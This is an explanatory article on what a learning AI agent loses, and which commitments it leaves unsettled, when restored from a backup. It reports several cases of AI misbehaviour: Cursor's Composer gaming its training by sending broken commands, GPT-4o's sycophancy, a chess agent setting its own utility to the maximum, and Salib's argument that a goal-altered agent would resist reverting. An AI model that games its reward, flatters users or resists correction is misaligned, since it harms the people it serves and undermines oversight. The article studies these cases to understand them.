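# Knowledge loss and divergence when a learning agent restores an earlier version of itself

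## What does it mean for a learning agent to restore an earlier version of itself?

A learning agent is an AI system that acts over time and keeps changes from its experience. Most current examples combine a large language model, a neural network that produces text, with software that lets the model search files, run programs, send messages or spend money. Experience can change several parts of such a system. Wang (2026) points out in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for instance by learning to choose the right tool.

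A learned component is any part of the agent that learning changes. The five learned components are the weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), stored memories, instructions, code and tools. A backup is a saved copy of some or all of these at one moment. Restoring means replacing the agent's current state with a backup and continuing from there.

The lost period is the time between making a backup and restoring it. The current version has whatever the agent learned in that time, and the earlier version lacks it. The two versions share an origin, and the differences that build up between them are their divergence. Restoring the earlier version does not cancel the agent's commitments, which are its promises, open tasks and used-up permissions. If the agent promised a customer a delivery date during the lost period, the customer still expects the delivery.

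### What a backup holds

A backup of the weights is a file containing all of them, often billions of numbers. The copy is exact, but nobody can tell what the agent has learned by reading it. Some developers avoid copying the whole network by training only a small addition to it. One such method, low-rank adaptation, adds thin layers of new weights to a base model that stays fixed. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, one of these additions takes no more memory than a short iPhone video. A nightly copy then takes little storage, but it works only with the base model the addition was trained on.

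Stored memories are notes from past sessions that the software looks up and adds to the model's input when they seem relevant. Their backup is a database snapshot that a person can read line by line. Instructions are also text, usually files that the model reads at the start of each session, so a backup keeps their wording from the day it was made. For code, the backup holds the source files of the program that controls when to call the model and what to do with its output. Tools are harder to back up because a backup can hold the agent's part of a tool, such as a script and the description that the model reads, but not the outside service it connects to, such as a bank or a supplier's website.

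*Digital Twin Field Log*, one developer's account, describes how a small system restores its earlier data. The developer noticed that updates replaced the agent's code, and that the code altered data that nothing protected. The developer added a function that, before any change, copies the agent's whole data folder into a new time-stamped folder and lists the copied files. A second function copies everything back. The system keeps the five most recent backups. They don't include code, which is already in git, a program that records every revision of a set of files.

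With separate mechanisms for data and code, the developer can return each to a different date. Restoring everything returns all components to the same moment, so they still fit together, but it discards all changes made since then. Restoring one component keeps what the others have learned, but the components may no longer match. For example, a memory from last week may direct the agent to a tool that last month's code does not contain. Sometimes a fix in place is enough, in which someone finds the faulty memory or line of code and corrects it in the current version without restoring anything.

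### The case for keeping backups

Agents that change themselves can harm themselves. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes, from modification. In the transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explains that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient performs better from then on, but one that subtly changes its goals may behave badly, by its previous goals, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, but he did not propose that they keep a saved copy.

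Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. In their model every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the choice of the policy (the rule for picking actions) that will be in charge at the next step. What happens depends on how the agent values its options. An "ignorant" agent predicts the future as if its present policy will always be in charge. Two plans that differ only in a self-modification then get exactly the same value, so the agent has no reason to avoid the one that ruins it. A "realistic" agent still judges by its current utility function *u*, but it predicts that the new policy will act:

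*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[ *u* + γ · *V*(new policy) ]

Here *Q* is the value of action *a* after history *h*, E is the expected value, γ discounts later steps, and *V* is the value of continuing with the new policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that starts out optimal by this measure will only switch to policies whose actions are as good, by its original standard, as those it would have taken without switching.

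The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. This assumption matters a great deal for real systems, and the paper names relaxing it as an important next step. The model does not count ordinary learning as self-modification, because a learner that adjusts its behaviour to experience is still following one fixed rule. In a footnote, the paper also sets aside the possibility that someone else changes the agent back. It would therefore be wrong to cite either work as an argument for backups, since they describe only the danger.

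Backups are useful when an agent cannot foresee the effect of a change to itself. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that Everitt and colleagues discuss, addresses this problem by rewriting its code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Keeping a backup takes much less work. The agent saves its current state, makes the change, watches the result, and goes back if it is worse. People who debate self-modification on AI safety forums tend to mention this briefly, as something any careful system would obviously do. *Digital Twin Field Log* adopts it as a design principle: "the system should be able to undo itself."

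The option to restore a backup looks attractive because it can make risky changes worth trying. Suppose a change turns out well with probability *p* and is then worth *G* over the agent's remaining life, and otherwise does harm *L* over the same span. Without a backup, the change is worth trying only if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*. With a backup, the agent suffers the bad change only until someone notices it. If *H* is the harm up to that point and *R* is the loss from restoring the backup, the condition becomes *pG* > (1 − *p*)(*H* + *R*). When *H* and *R* are both small relative to *G*, even a change that is unlikely to succeed is worth trying.

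An experiment from November 2026 comes close to these ideal conditions. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights, a set of graded practice problems in mathematics and a workspace without training tools. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, and then submitted the edit or withdrew it. In eight reported sessions under one protocol, it submitted three times and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

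None of those failures lost more than a session's work, because every session began from the original weights. *R* was practically zero because the original lacked only the edit being tested. The evidence is thin in other respects. It covers one model family and only mathematics, it has not been peer reviewed, and the newspaper could find no independent replication. It is still a very good illustration of a trial that loses little when it fails.

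Another difficulty is who decides to restore the earlier version. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, raised this problem in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum. An AI that modifies itself may produce a successor with different goals, he wrote, and that successor "would not want to revert to the original" because it would want to keep its new goals. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem with a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. From then on, its only concern is that nobody changes the setting back.

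Salib's objection seems right for an agent that holds its own backups and has had its goals altered. It is much weaker when the damage is to the agent's abilities, because an agent whose goals are unchanged has good reason to return to a more capable state, provided it can tell that it has got worse. The objection also matters less when people outside the agent keep the copies and can restore them without its cooperation, as companies do today.

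### A restore that discarded no learning from use

In spring 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier model on a very large scale, as it describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On Thursday 24 April it began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, automated evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI did not catch the problem before the release, but it was clear by Sunday.

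OpenAI first tried to fix the model without replacing it. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid introducing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

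The withdrawn model had been in use for days but had learned nothing from that use. OpenAI trains each update before release by fine-tuning a base model on examples of good responses, then adjusting it further with reward signals. One new signal in this update came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, so users shaped the model only through clicks that OpenAI had collected earlier. The weights of such a model stay frozen after release. As Transformer notes, praising a model during a chat therefore has no effect on its weights.

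The weights that OpenAI withdrew on Monday were the same ones it had released on Thursday. Along with the flattery, the restore removed intended improvements, including fresher data and better use of memory, but OpenAI had made these itself and could attempt them again. The model had learned nothing from that weekend's conversations, so the restore lost no knowledge gained from them. OpenAI describes replacing the model and editing its instructions but mentions no change to the memories that ChatGPT keeps about individual users, so this was a restore of one component of a larger system.

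### Which deployed systems learn in use

As of late 2026, deployed systems that learn in use do so mostly by changing text stored outside the model, which itself stays frozen. According to an article in Transformer, Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, can recall details about a user because the software stores information from chats in a separate database. The article uses "learning" only for changes to a model's weights, so it excludes this kind of memory. That definition is misleading when discussing restores, because an agent whose database is rolled back two months loses two months of experience.

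Products now rely on such stores for consequential work. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of an agent that runs on its own cloud computer, watches a user's connected apps and keeps working after the user closes the program. The agent carries over memory, skills and app connections from the user's existing account. It can look for unpaid invoices, prepare payroll for review and buy things with a virtual card. Anthropic says the agent asks permission before it pays, signs, sends or deletes anything.

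What a restore would undo depends on where corrections are stored, and workplace software differs in this. PromptQL's *AI Tool That Learns From Team Corrections and Gets Smarter Over Time* (2026) compares several products, one of which PromptQL sells. By its account, the search tool Glean keeps memories for each user, who can edit or delete them. With Notion AI, a person corrects the underlying page and the answers change accordingly. PromptQL writes corrections into a shared wiki once someone has approved them. Restoring Glean's memories to last month's version would erase a month of corrections, while a corrected Notion page would survive because it is stored outside the agent.

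It is much rarer for an agent to update its weights during use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is an exception, and at times retrains its own model on live user data several times a day. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network overwrites old knowledge as it learns. Google's Titans design tries to avoid this by freezing the main model and attaching a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, so a backup of the module alone would capture everything the weights had learned in use. The Rio Times also describes work by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT in which the large model GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. This laboratory result suggests that changing a tiny share of a network's weights can change its abilities substantially.

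### An invented example: the purchasing agent

This example is invented, though the real products above already do parts of the job. A company runs a purchasing agent that compares suppliers, places orders, checks each invoice against the order and the delivery note, and approves the invoice for payment. The agent learns every day through all five components. It writes notes on suppliers, revises its own instructions, improves its checking scripts and connects to new suppliers' ordering systems, and a short round of training each evening adjusts its weights. Shortly after midnight, the company makes a full backup.

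On day 30 the agent learns to pass one supplier's invoices unchecked, because they have matched the orders for weeks. Nothing visibly breaks, and the agent continues to place orders, agree delivery dates and learn useful things about other suppliers. On day 90 an accountant finds that the supplier has charged twice for the same goods. The detection delay is the time between a harmful change entering the agent and someone noticing it, here 60 days. OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of people using its model, needed about three days to notice a harmful change.

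The newest backup without the bad habit is from the first minutes of day 30. If the company restores it on day 90, the lost period is also 60 days. The company could instead find and remove the habit in the current version, but it does not yet know whether the habit is in a supplier note, an instruction, a script or the weights. Or it could restore the old version and try to recover some of what the agent has learned since. The three main ways to do this are merging, which combines changes from both versions into one; replay, which trains or runs the earlier version on recorded experience from the lost period; and distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another.

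This assumes that the company still has the copy from day 30. If the company had kept only the last five backups, as in *Digital Twin Field Log*, the oldest one on day 90 would date from day 86, and all five would contain the habit.

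## What does the earlier version not know?

If the company restores the purchasing agent's day-30 copy on day 90, the agent loses what it learned in between. It no longer knows that one supplier has raised its prices and another has moved its warehouse. It loses skills, such as a quicker script for matching invoices with delivery notes. It also loses its familiarity with particular people and systems, such as the clerk who answers only in the morning and the ordering website that empties the basket after ten minutes. Finally, it forgets what went wrong, and with it the lesson that it should not pass a particular supplier's invoices unchecked.

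Restoring an earlier version causes a lasting loss only of knowledge that existed nowhere but in the current version. The new prices are on the supplier's website, so the earlier version can find them in a few minutes. The script is not lost if the company keeps its code in git and leaves code out of the restore. The clerk's habits probably exist only in the agent's notes. So does the record of how a supplier behaved during a strike in week six, which the agent cannot learn again until the next strike. The company can keep the notes by saving the current version to a file before replacing it. But that file also contains the fault, and moving the notes safely into the earlier version is a separate problem.

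### Facts that have changed

The best evidence on outdated facts comes from language models that are asked about events after their training cutoff, the date at which their training data end. Such a model is much like a restored agent, which is capable but lacks information about recent events. *FinCutBench* (2026) tests this with 45 monthly sets of 200 questions about financial research reports, indicators and market data. Between the first four and the last four months of the period tested, the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, fell by 46.8 percentage points and that of GPT-6 Astra by 50.2. To check whether the later questions were simply harder, the researchers put the same questions to older Qwen2.5 models, which were released before the period began and so could not have learned the answers in training. Their accuracy fell by only 3.3 and 3.9 points, so harder questions explain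 very little of the decline.

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer or answer anyway. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), one model got full marks on 7.9% of 252 questions about events after its cutoff and no marks on 81.4%. The original Mistral model, used for comparison, refused nearly all questions about 2025, which is safer behavior for a restored agent. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls an answer that was once true "stale recall". In its example, a Llama 2 model with data up to September 2022 names Tuchel as the 2026 coach of the football club PSG, when the coach is Luis Enrique. Stale recall is the error to expect after a restore, because most notes in a backup were true when copied and nothing marks the ones that are now out of date.

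Missing facts can also make an agent reject true information. *HALLMARK* (2026) measures how well models spot made-up citations. In one comparison, four of the nine models, including GPT-5.1, wrongly flagged genuine recent papers 35 to 62 percentage points more often. The size of these increases is uncertain, because changing only the prompt's wording moved the error rates by 10 to 37 points. Still, a restored purchasing agent could mistake a supplier that the company took on in week five for a fraud.

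A model's knowledge can fade gradually before its training cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) groups accuracy by the year of the medical guideline in question and finds a roughly linear decline, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. *LibEvoBench* (2026) finds a similar decline for code. Models did worse on newer versions of programming interfaces that keep changing, even when their training data postdated every version in the test, while scores stayed flat on interfaces that didn't change. The paper attributes the decline to how little code used the new versions when the models were trained. *TiEBe* (2025), by contrast, finds steady recall of world events from 2015 to 2022 and then a marked drop that lines up with the models' cutoffs. The results probably differ because newspapers cover a major event at once, while technical material takes years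 to accumulate. If so, weights saved on day 30 are already weak on technical developments from the months before day 30.

These figures overstate the loss for most restores. They describe models working unaided, whereas an agent in use can search. The tests also span years, while a restore often loses only weeks. If an agent learns only by writing notes, a restore brings back its old notes but doesn't change the model or its cutoff. However, *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarises earlier research in which newer models were more capable but often lost accuracy faster on tasks set after their release.

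Models' skills seem to go out of date more slowly than their factual knowledge. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) gave nine models puzzles that people had posted online, and every model scored lower on those posted after its cutoff than on those from 2020 or earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped by 8 points, compared with 46.8 on the financial questions. Only the three largest drops, of 16 to 24 points, exceed twice their standard error, since only 56 puzzles postdate the cutoffs. The scores may also have dropped because recent puzzles are harder or because the models saw the old ones in training. The earlier version of an agent can therefore probably still do what it could on the day it was copied, but it lacks any skill gained since.

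### How much agents gain between checkpoints

Researchers measure such gains by testing an agent at checkpoints, which are saved versions that could each serve as a backup. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent Plasticity* with models whose weights stayed fixed. After each round of games, the model studied the results and revised its library of Python tools, strategies and notes. Every game began in a fresh context, so only the library carried over. In the main chess setting, the agent played 16 training games per round against a weakened version of the chess program Stockfish, and 12 test games against the same class of opponent. The model never saw the records of the test games, so they show whether its lessons hold in games it has not studied.

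Over 20 rounds, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, rose from 37.5% to 73.3% of the available points, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%. The later figures are averages over the last five checkpoints, which is sensible because a single game is worth 8 points. Restoring the first checkpoint would lose about 36 points for Fable 5 and 41 for Opus 5.

The study also puts a price on the learning. Its measure, plasticity, divides the gain in score by what the agent spent to achieve it:

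*P* = (*S*<sub>T</sub> − *S*<sub>0</sub>) / *C*<sub>T</sub>

*S*<sub>0</sub> and *S*<sub>T</sub> are the scores at the first and latest checkpoints, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the cost in dollars of all model calls for training games and revisions up to the latest checkpoint. For the main comparison, Singh and colleagues fitted a curve to each agent's scores and measured the gain per dollar up to the point where the curve had completed 90% of its rise. Averaged over chess, Go and the board game Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, Opus 5 gained 233 and Fable 5 gained 57. At those rates, 30 points cost about $100 for Sol and more than $500 for Fable 5. This gives a rough estimate of what it would cost an agent to regain the same skill, though the rates depend on the providers' prices and the fitted curve.

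Learning curves flatten, so when the backup was made matters more than how long the lost period was. In the dungeon game NetHack, Claude Opus 5.5 had made 90% of its fitted gain by checkpoint 11 of 40, at a cost of $1,072.73. Restoring checkpoint 12 at the end of the run would discard 28 rounds of work but little lasting improvement, while restoring checkpoint 0 after 11 rounds would discard nearly all the improvement.

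Part of such a gain is familiarity with one system. In one NetHack game, the text screen showed an open door with the same character as a wall. The route-planning program that GPT-5.6 Sol had written never treated the door as passable, so the agent kicked the door, declared the level sealed and finished with 119 points. In the same game, Opus 5.5's program also stalled, but the agent used a travel command to get past the door and scored 15,718. The fact about the door could be written down in one line. Familiarity with people is harder to check, and none of these studies measured it, although it is perhaps the knowledge most likely to exist in only one place.

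*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained its coding model Composer by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to reward signals. Cursor collected billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current model and turned their reactions into rewards. It then adjusted all the weights, ran the new version through its test suites and released it if it had not got worse. Each cycle took about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, comparing two versions on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delay fell by 10.3%.

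Jackson and colleagues do not state how long the test ran or how many checkpoints lay between the versions, so the gain per checkpoint is unknown. If the 2 or 3 percent gain took dozens of five-hour cycles, an agent restored to the previous day's checkpoint would lose almost no skill.

Cursor does not train every model this way. In late April 2026, a user complained in the forum thread *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026) that the newer Composer 2 had become far worse within three days, and suspected that the five-hour updates were the cause. Cursor replied that it does not retrain Composer 2 every five hours: "The checkpoint is static." So at that time, Composer 2 had learned nothing from use that a restore could discard.

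Some agents that appear to learn have very little to lose by returning to an earlier version. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) audited their own agent, which translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The agent stored its experience and adjusted its choice of strategy over seven batches of training examples. After each batch, the researchers froze it and tested it on the same 367 unseen pieces of code. Its score, the share of checks on which its output agreed with a related example from the documentation, rose from 0.141 to 0.155. The paired gain over its starting state on the same groups of tasks was 0.012, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.022.

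The team traced this small improvement and found that the agent had no verified experience until the seventh batch. The score rose after the fifth batch, when the agent switched every task at once to another strategy, and again after the seventh, when one verified example was included with 97% of the tasks. Grynets and colleagues conclude that the rise coincides "not with growing knowledge" but with this switch and this one example. Most of the test pieces also shared their reference answer with a training example. On the 103 that did not, memory improved the score by 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. Anyone who restored this agent to its first checkpoint could recover the loss by changing one setting and copying one file.

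A gain may also apply only to the conditions in which the agent made it. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues tested nine ways of carrying experience forward on simulated trading tasks. Seven of them beat an agent that learned nothing when the new tasks resembled the practice tasks. Four of those seven did worse than that agent when the researchers changed what the agent being tested could observe or whom it traded against. The number of days lost is therefore a poor guide to how much skill the agent gained in them. Running both versions on the same unseen tasks is the reliable way to find out.

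### Why the earlier version can repeat the mistake

The day-30 copy was saved just before the purchasing agent adopted its bad habit, and it contains the weeks of matching invoices that led to that habit. Unless something else has changed, the restored agent will probably make the same choice again, perhaps within a day.

One of the chess agents gives direct evidence of this. In a training game at checkpoint 14, GPT-5.6 Sol made an early queen move that Stockfish rated as a mistake worth about one pawn, and lost. The model then added the position and the move to a list of moves to avoid inside its own chess program. Two checkpoints later, the program reached the same position and played a knight move instead. When Singh and colleagues deleted that single entry, the later programs played the queen move again, even though they kept everything else the agent had learned since. The entry covers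 only one position, so the result shows how a specific lesson disappears but is weaker evidence about general ones.

Writing a warning into the earlier version's instructions does not always prevent the mistake. From checkpoint 5 on, GPT-5.5's notes and code forbade a certain early pawn capture. At checkpoint 20 the agent made the capture anyway and lost the game, because its code chose the move from a list of prepared openings before the checks ran. The mistake continued even as rules against it accumulated. Before relying on a warning, the company should give the restored purchasing agent a few of the supplier's invoices and see whether it checks them.

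A lesson is safest when it is stored outside the agent. Cursor's Composer model at one point learned to send a deliberately broken command whenever it was likely to fail a task, because training discarded such cases instead of penalizing them. Cursor changed the training so that broken commands counted against the model. If Cursor later restored weights from before the trick, the corrected reward would still be in place. If it also restored the old reward code, the trick would work again and the model could rediscover it. OpenAI was in the safer position when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, because its staff knew what had happened and could apply the lesson to the next update, even though the earlier model contained no trace of the episode.

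### Old abilities that come back

An agent can also forget as it learns, and restoring an earlier version then recovers some of what it lost. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, tested for this in agents that rewrite their workflows, collect skills, retrain their weights or keep notes. In the memory experiment, the model itself stayed fixed while it gathered notes on one set of mathematics problems and then updated them on a new set. Accuracy on the old problems, averaged over six combinations of topic and model, fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, but only to 83.3% when the researchers protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful. Without that protection, restoring the notes from before the new problems would have recovered about two percentage points on the old ones.

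The abstract's figures of 41.8% and 52.8% on simple tasks compare two agents after both had rewritten their workflows, one without constraints and one that had to preserve its earlier behaviour. Neither is a score from before the rewriting, so they cannot show what a restore would recover.

Yu and colleagues also work out when forgetting should happen. If an agent is at its best on the old tasks and then takes a small step towards the new ones, the increase in its error on the old tasks is approximately

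(η² / 2) · *g*ᵀ*Wg*

Here η is the step size, *g* is the direction in which training on the new tasks pushes the agent, and *W* records how steeply the error on the old tasks rises in each direction. The expression is zero if the new tasks push only in directions that don't affect the old ones, so forgetting depends on how much old and new tasks rely on the same parts of the agent. This fits weights best and is at most an analogy for a folder of notes, where forgetting has a simpler cause. In the skills experiment, the agent could keep 30 skills and removed the least-used ones first when the store was full, including geometry skills after the tasks had moved on to number theory.

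Lin and colleagues found less forgetting. They tested a trading skill after two practice episodes and again after three episodes on unrelated tasks. They counted only drops in the score, so even an agent that learned nothing showed some loss by chance. Eight of the nine methods lost less than that agent. The exception, SkillOpt, lost only slightly more on average but much more in its worst tenth of cases. These results suggest that restoring an earlier version would recover little for most agents and a great deal for a few.

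Learning went badly for several agents in the game experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40% in Go before any learning and between 10% and 25% over its last six checkpoints. Opus 5 improved at Go until the final checkpoint, when it made an error building a tool and its score dropped sharply. GPT-5.6 Luna's chess notes eventually included an instruction to copy the first legal move on the list, which lost it a knight in one game. Each agent had only one run per game, so chance may account for part of this. Size alone can also make a store harder to search. When Grynets and colleagues added artificial rules to a base of 12 migration rules to bring it to 1,200, the margin by which the right rule outscored the best irrelevant one in a search shrank by 54%.

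Restoring an earlier version cannot fix some declines, because nothing in the agent has changed. GPT-5.5 used its saved chess tools for nearly every relevant move up to checkpoint 8, but for only a third to a half of them from checkpoint 9 on, although the tools were the same. Restoring checkpoint 8 would replace its files with identical ones. Similarly, the staff member who examined the Cursor user's bad session found a bug, empty responses, a usage limit and an overlong conversation, none of which older weights would have fixed.

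### The net loss

Let *K* be the net loss of knowledge, which is one part of the loss from restoring that the earlier formula called *R*:

*K* = *U* + *C* − *A*

*U* is the value of what existed only in the current version and cannot be recovered. *C* is the effort of looking up or relearning the rest, and *A* is the value of old abilities that the current version had lost and the earlier one still has. The harmful habit does not appear because the restore is meant to remove it.

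*K* can be negative. If someone restores Opus 5's next-to-last Go checkpoint, *U* and *C* amount to one round of notes while *A* is the entire final drop, so the agent gains from the restore. For the migration agent, *K* is close to zero. Fable 5's 36 points in chess are harder to interpret because a difference between two test scores already combines gains and losses. It also overstates *K* wherever relearning the skill would take less than the skill is worth, and it leaves out whatever the test does not cover, such as the fact that the clerk answers only in the morning.

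For the purchasing agent, the warning about the supplier belongs in *C*, because the accountant can give it to the agent in one sentence. If nobody does, the company loses the warning too and may make the same costly mistake again.

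## What becomes of promises and actions made since the backup?

Restoring the purchasing agent changes the agent and leaves the rest of the world as it is. Suppose that on day 70 the agent promised a packaging supplier to take 400 boxes at a fixed price, and the supplier began to make them. When the company goes back to the day-30 version on day 90, the promise disappears from the agent's notes, but the supplier still has the agent's email and a half-finished batch of boxes. The loss from restoring, *R*, therefore has a second part besides the net loss of knowledge *K*. Call it *S*, the cost of settling commitments that the agent no longer knows about:

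*R* = *K* + *S*

*S* is small when the backup covers everything the agent touched. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a database without permission, and the database was restored from saved copies, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* In the same article, Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells a tool for reversing agents' changes to files, databases and code, warns that bank transfers and anything else outside a customer's own systems are harder to undo.

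### A situation that may never have existed

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, model the moment after a restore. The components that the backup covers return to their saved state. Components outside the backup may keep their current state, start afresh or come from some other source. The outside world, which includes suppliers, banks, mailboxes and the lasting effects of the agent's own actions, stays in the present. For the purchasing agent, the result is

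*X* = (*s*<sub>30</sub>, ρ, *W*<sub>90</sub>)

Here *X* is the situation in which the agent resumes work, *s*<sub>30</sub> is the state of the restored components on day 30, ρ is whatever state the other components are in, and *W*<sub>90</sub> is the world on day 90. *s*<sub>30</sub>, ρ and *W*<sub>90</sub> may never have existed together. For example, on day 30 nobody was making boxes for the company, and on day 90 the agent knew that somebody was. Restoring a full backup removes ρ but does not change *W*.

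Wu and colleagues require that whatever an agent carries across a restore fit a single history that could have happened without the restore. A restore can break this rule by creating an impossible combination, such as a note that a file passed its tests alongside an older copy on which those tests were never run. It can also produce a state that looks normal but leads to a forbidden step. For example, an agent that has already used a one-time approval to pay an invoice may still have the approval after a restore and see the invoice as unpaid, so it could pay again.

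### Promises, open tasks and used permissions

A forgotten promise causes trouble because someone else has already acted on it. After the restore, the purchasing agent does not expect the 400 boxes, so it may order boxes elsewhere. When the first batch arrives, the agent may refuse the invoice because it finds no matching order. The agent is just as likely to make the opposite error and keep a promise twice. If the day-30 copy lists a promise that the agent kept on day 40, the restored agent will treat the promise as open and may keep it again.

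Restoring an earlier version can leave tasks half finished. Suppose that on day 89 the agent cancels a pallet order with one supplier, intending to place it with another the next morning. The restored day-30 version has no record of the cancellation or the plan, so the company has no pallets on order and no one is trying to order them. Wu and colleagues give an example with access keys. An agent requests a new key from a cloud service, intending to record the key's identifier and then cancel the old key, but it fails before recording the identifier. The restored agent requests another key and manages that one, while the key it requested first stays active and untracked.

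A restore can make used permissions appear unused. Suppose a manager approves one payment of €6,000 on day 29, the company makes its backup just after midnight on day 30, and the agent pays at noon that day. The approval is still unused in the backup, so the restored agent could pay again on day 90. Permissions that the company has withdrawn can return as well. If it lowered the agent's spending limit on day 50 by editing the agent's instructions, the restore brings back the old limit, though a limit that the bank enforces would stay in force.

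*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that keep state between sessions. The survey counts open tasks, permissions and outside commitments as part of that state, along with memories. Ding and colleagues argue that commitments to outsiders must remain traceable to the records inside the agent that authorised them. A restore breaks this link for commitments made since the backup, because it removes the records but leaves the commitments. Ding and colleagues also found that the 435 works they classified focus more on accumulating and retrieving state than on recovering it.

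### The output commit problem

Computer scientists studied a version of this difficulty decades ago, in networks of programs that exchange messages and sometimes crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) notes that a printer cannot take back a printed character and a cash machine cannot recover money it has handed out. The survey therefore models the outside world as a special program that never fails and can never return to an earlier state. Before the system sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends the message, whatever fails later. This is the output commit problem, a name the survey traces to a 1985 paper by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini. The survey also takes from that paper the requirement that, after recovery, the system's internal state be "consistent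 with the observable behavior of the system before the failure". The day-30 purchasing agent fails this test when the packaging supplier asks about its boxes.

One solution is to save the state of all the programs together before every outgoing message, which makes each message wait. Another is to log every event that can't be predicted from a program's state, such as the arrival of a message. After a crash, the program starts from its last saved state and replays the log in the original order until it is back in the state it was in before the crash. Strom and Yemini made this faster. In their method, described in the patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, programs carry on before the log is complete. The system holds back only messages that leave it, and releases each one once the log contains everything the message depends on. If a program resends an internal message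 during replay, the receiver deletes the duplicate.

Replay of this kind assumes that a program in the same state with the same input always does the same thing. The patent states that this is true of its programs, but it is not true of language models. Crash recovery tries to restore the last state before the failure, but the purchasing company wants to escape that state because it contains the bad habit. A perfect replay of all 60 days would bring back the habit along with the promise about the boxes.

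Holding messages back is also of limited use here. *Cordon* (2026) proposes holding a language-model agent's outside actions until software has checked them as a group against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. This can stop an error that is visible at the time, but the error here took 60 days to detect, and no supplier will wait that long for an order.

### The domino effect

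Restoring one program can force others to go back too. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a sender that returns to a state before it sent a message, while the receiver still has the message. No correct run could include a message that was received but never sent, so the receiver must also go back to a time before the message arrived. That may undo messages the receiver had sent to other programs, which then have to go back as well. If each program makes its backups on its own schedule, the chain can run all the way to the start and undo all the work. They call this the domino effect, a term they credit to Brian Randell's work from 1975.

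Suppose the company also has a planning agent and a sales agent, and each makes its own backups:

- The purchasing agent goes back to day 30. On day 70 it had told the planning agent when the boxes would arrive, so the planning agent must return to its last backup before that, from day 60.
- On day 65 the planning agent had given the sales agent a production date. The sales agent's last backup before day 65 is from day 20.
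- On day 25 the sales agent had sent the purchasing agent a forecast, and the purchasing agent's day-30 copy contains it. The purchasing agent now has to go back again, to a backup from before the forecast arrived.

The rule applies in only one direction. If only the planning agent returned to day 60, the purchasing agent's message would count as sent but not yet received. This state is normal, and delivering the message again would repair it.

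The usual protection is to coordinate the backups, so that every program saves its state at a point consistent with the others. For the company, this would mean that all three agents return to day 30 and no further. That limits the damage, but three agents lose 60 days instead of one. In Strom and Yemini's patent, every message instead carries a list of the latest events on which it depends. Each program merges the lists it receives, keeping the more recent entry for every sender. After a failure, the lists show which programs have relied on lost events, and only those programs return to an earlier state.

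Such lists could help the company even if it leaves the other agents alone. If the purchasing agent had told the planning agent that one supplier's invoices need no checking, the company would want to find that message and remove its effects. For an ordinary delivery date, telling the restored agent what it promised takes much less work than making the planning agent forget. With the packaging supplier, the company can only tell the restored agent what it promised, since it cannot restore another business to day 69.

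### Why restored agents act twice

Programmers normally prevent duplicate payments by attaching a unique reference number to each request. If a program fails and repeats the request, the bank recognizes the number and ignores the repeat. A small experiment in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents built on language models can defeat this protection even when the bank's software has no fault.

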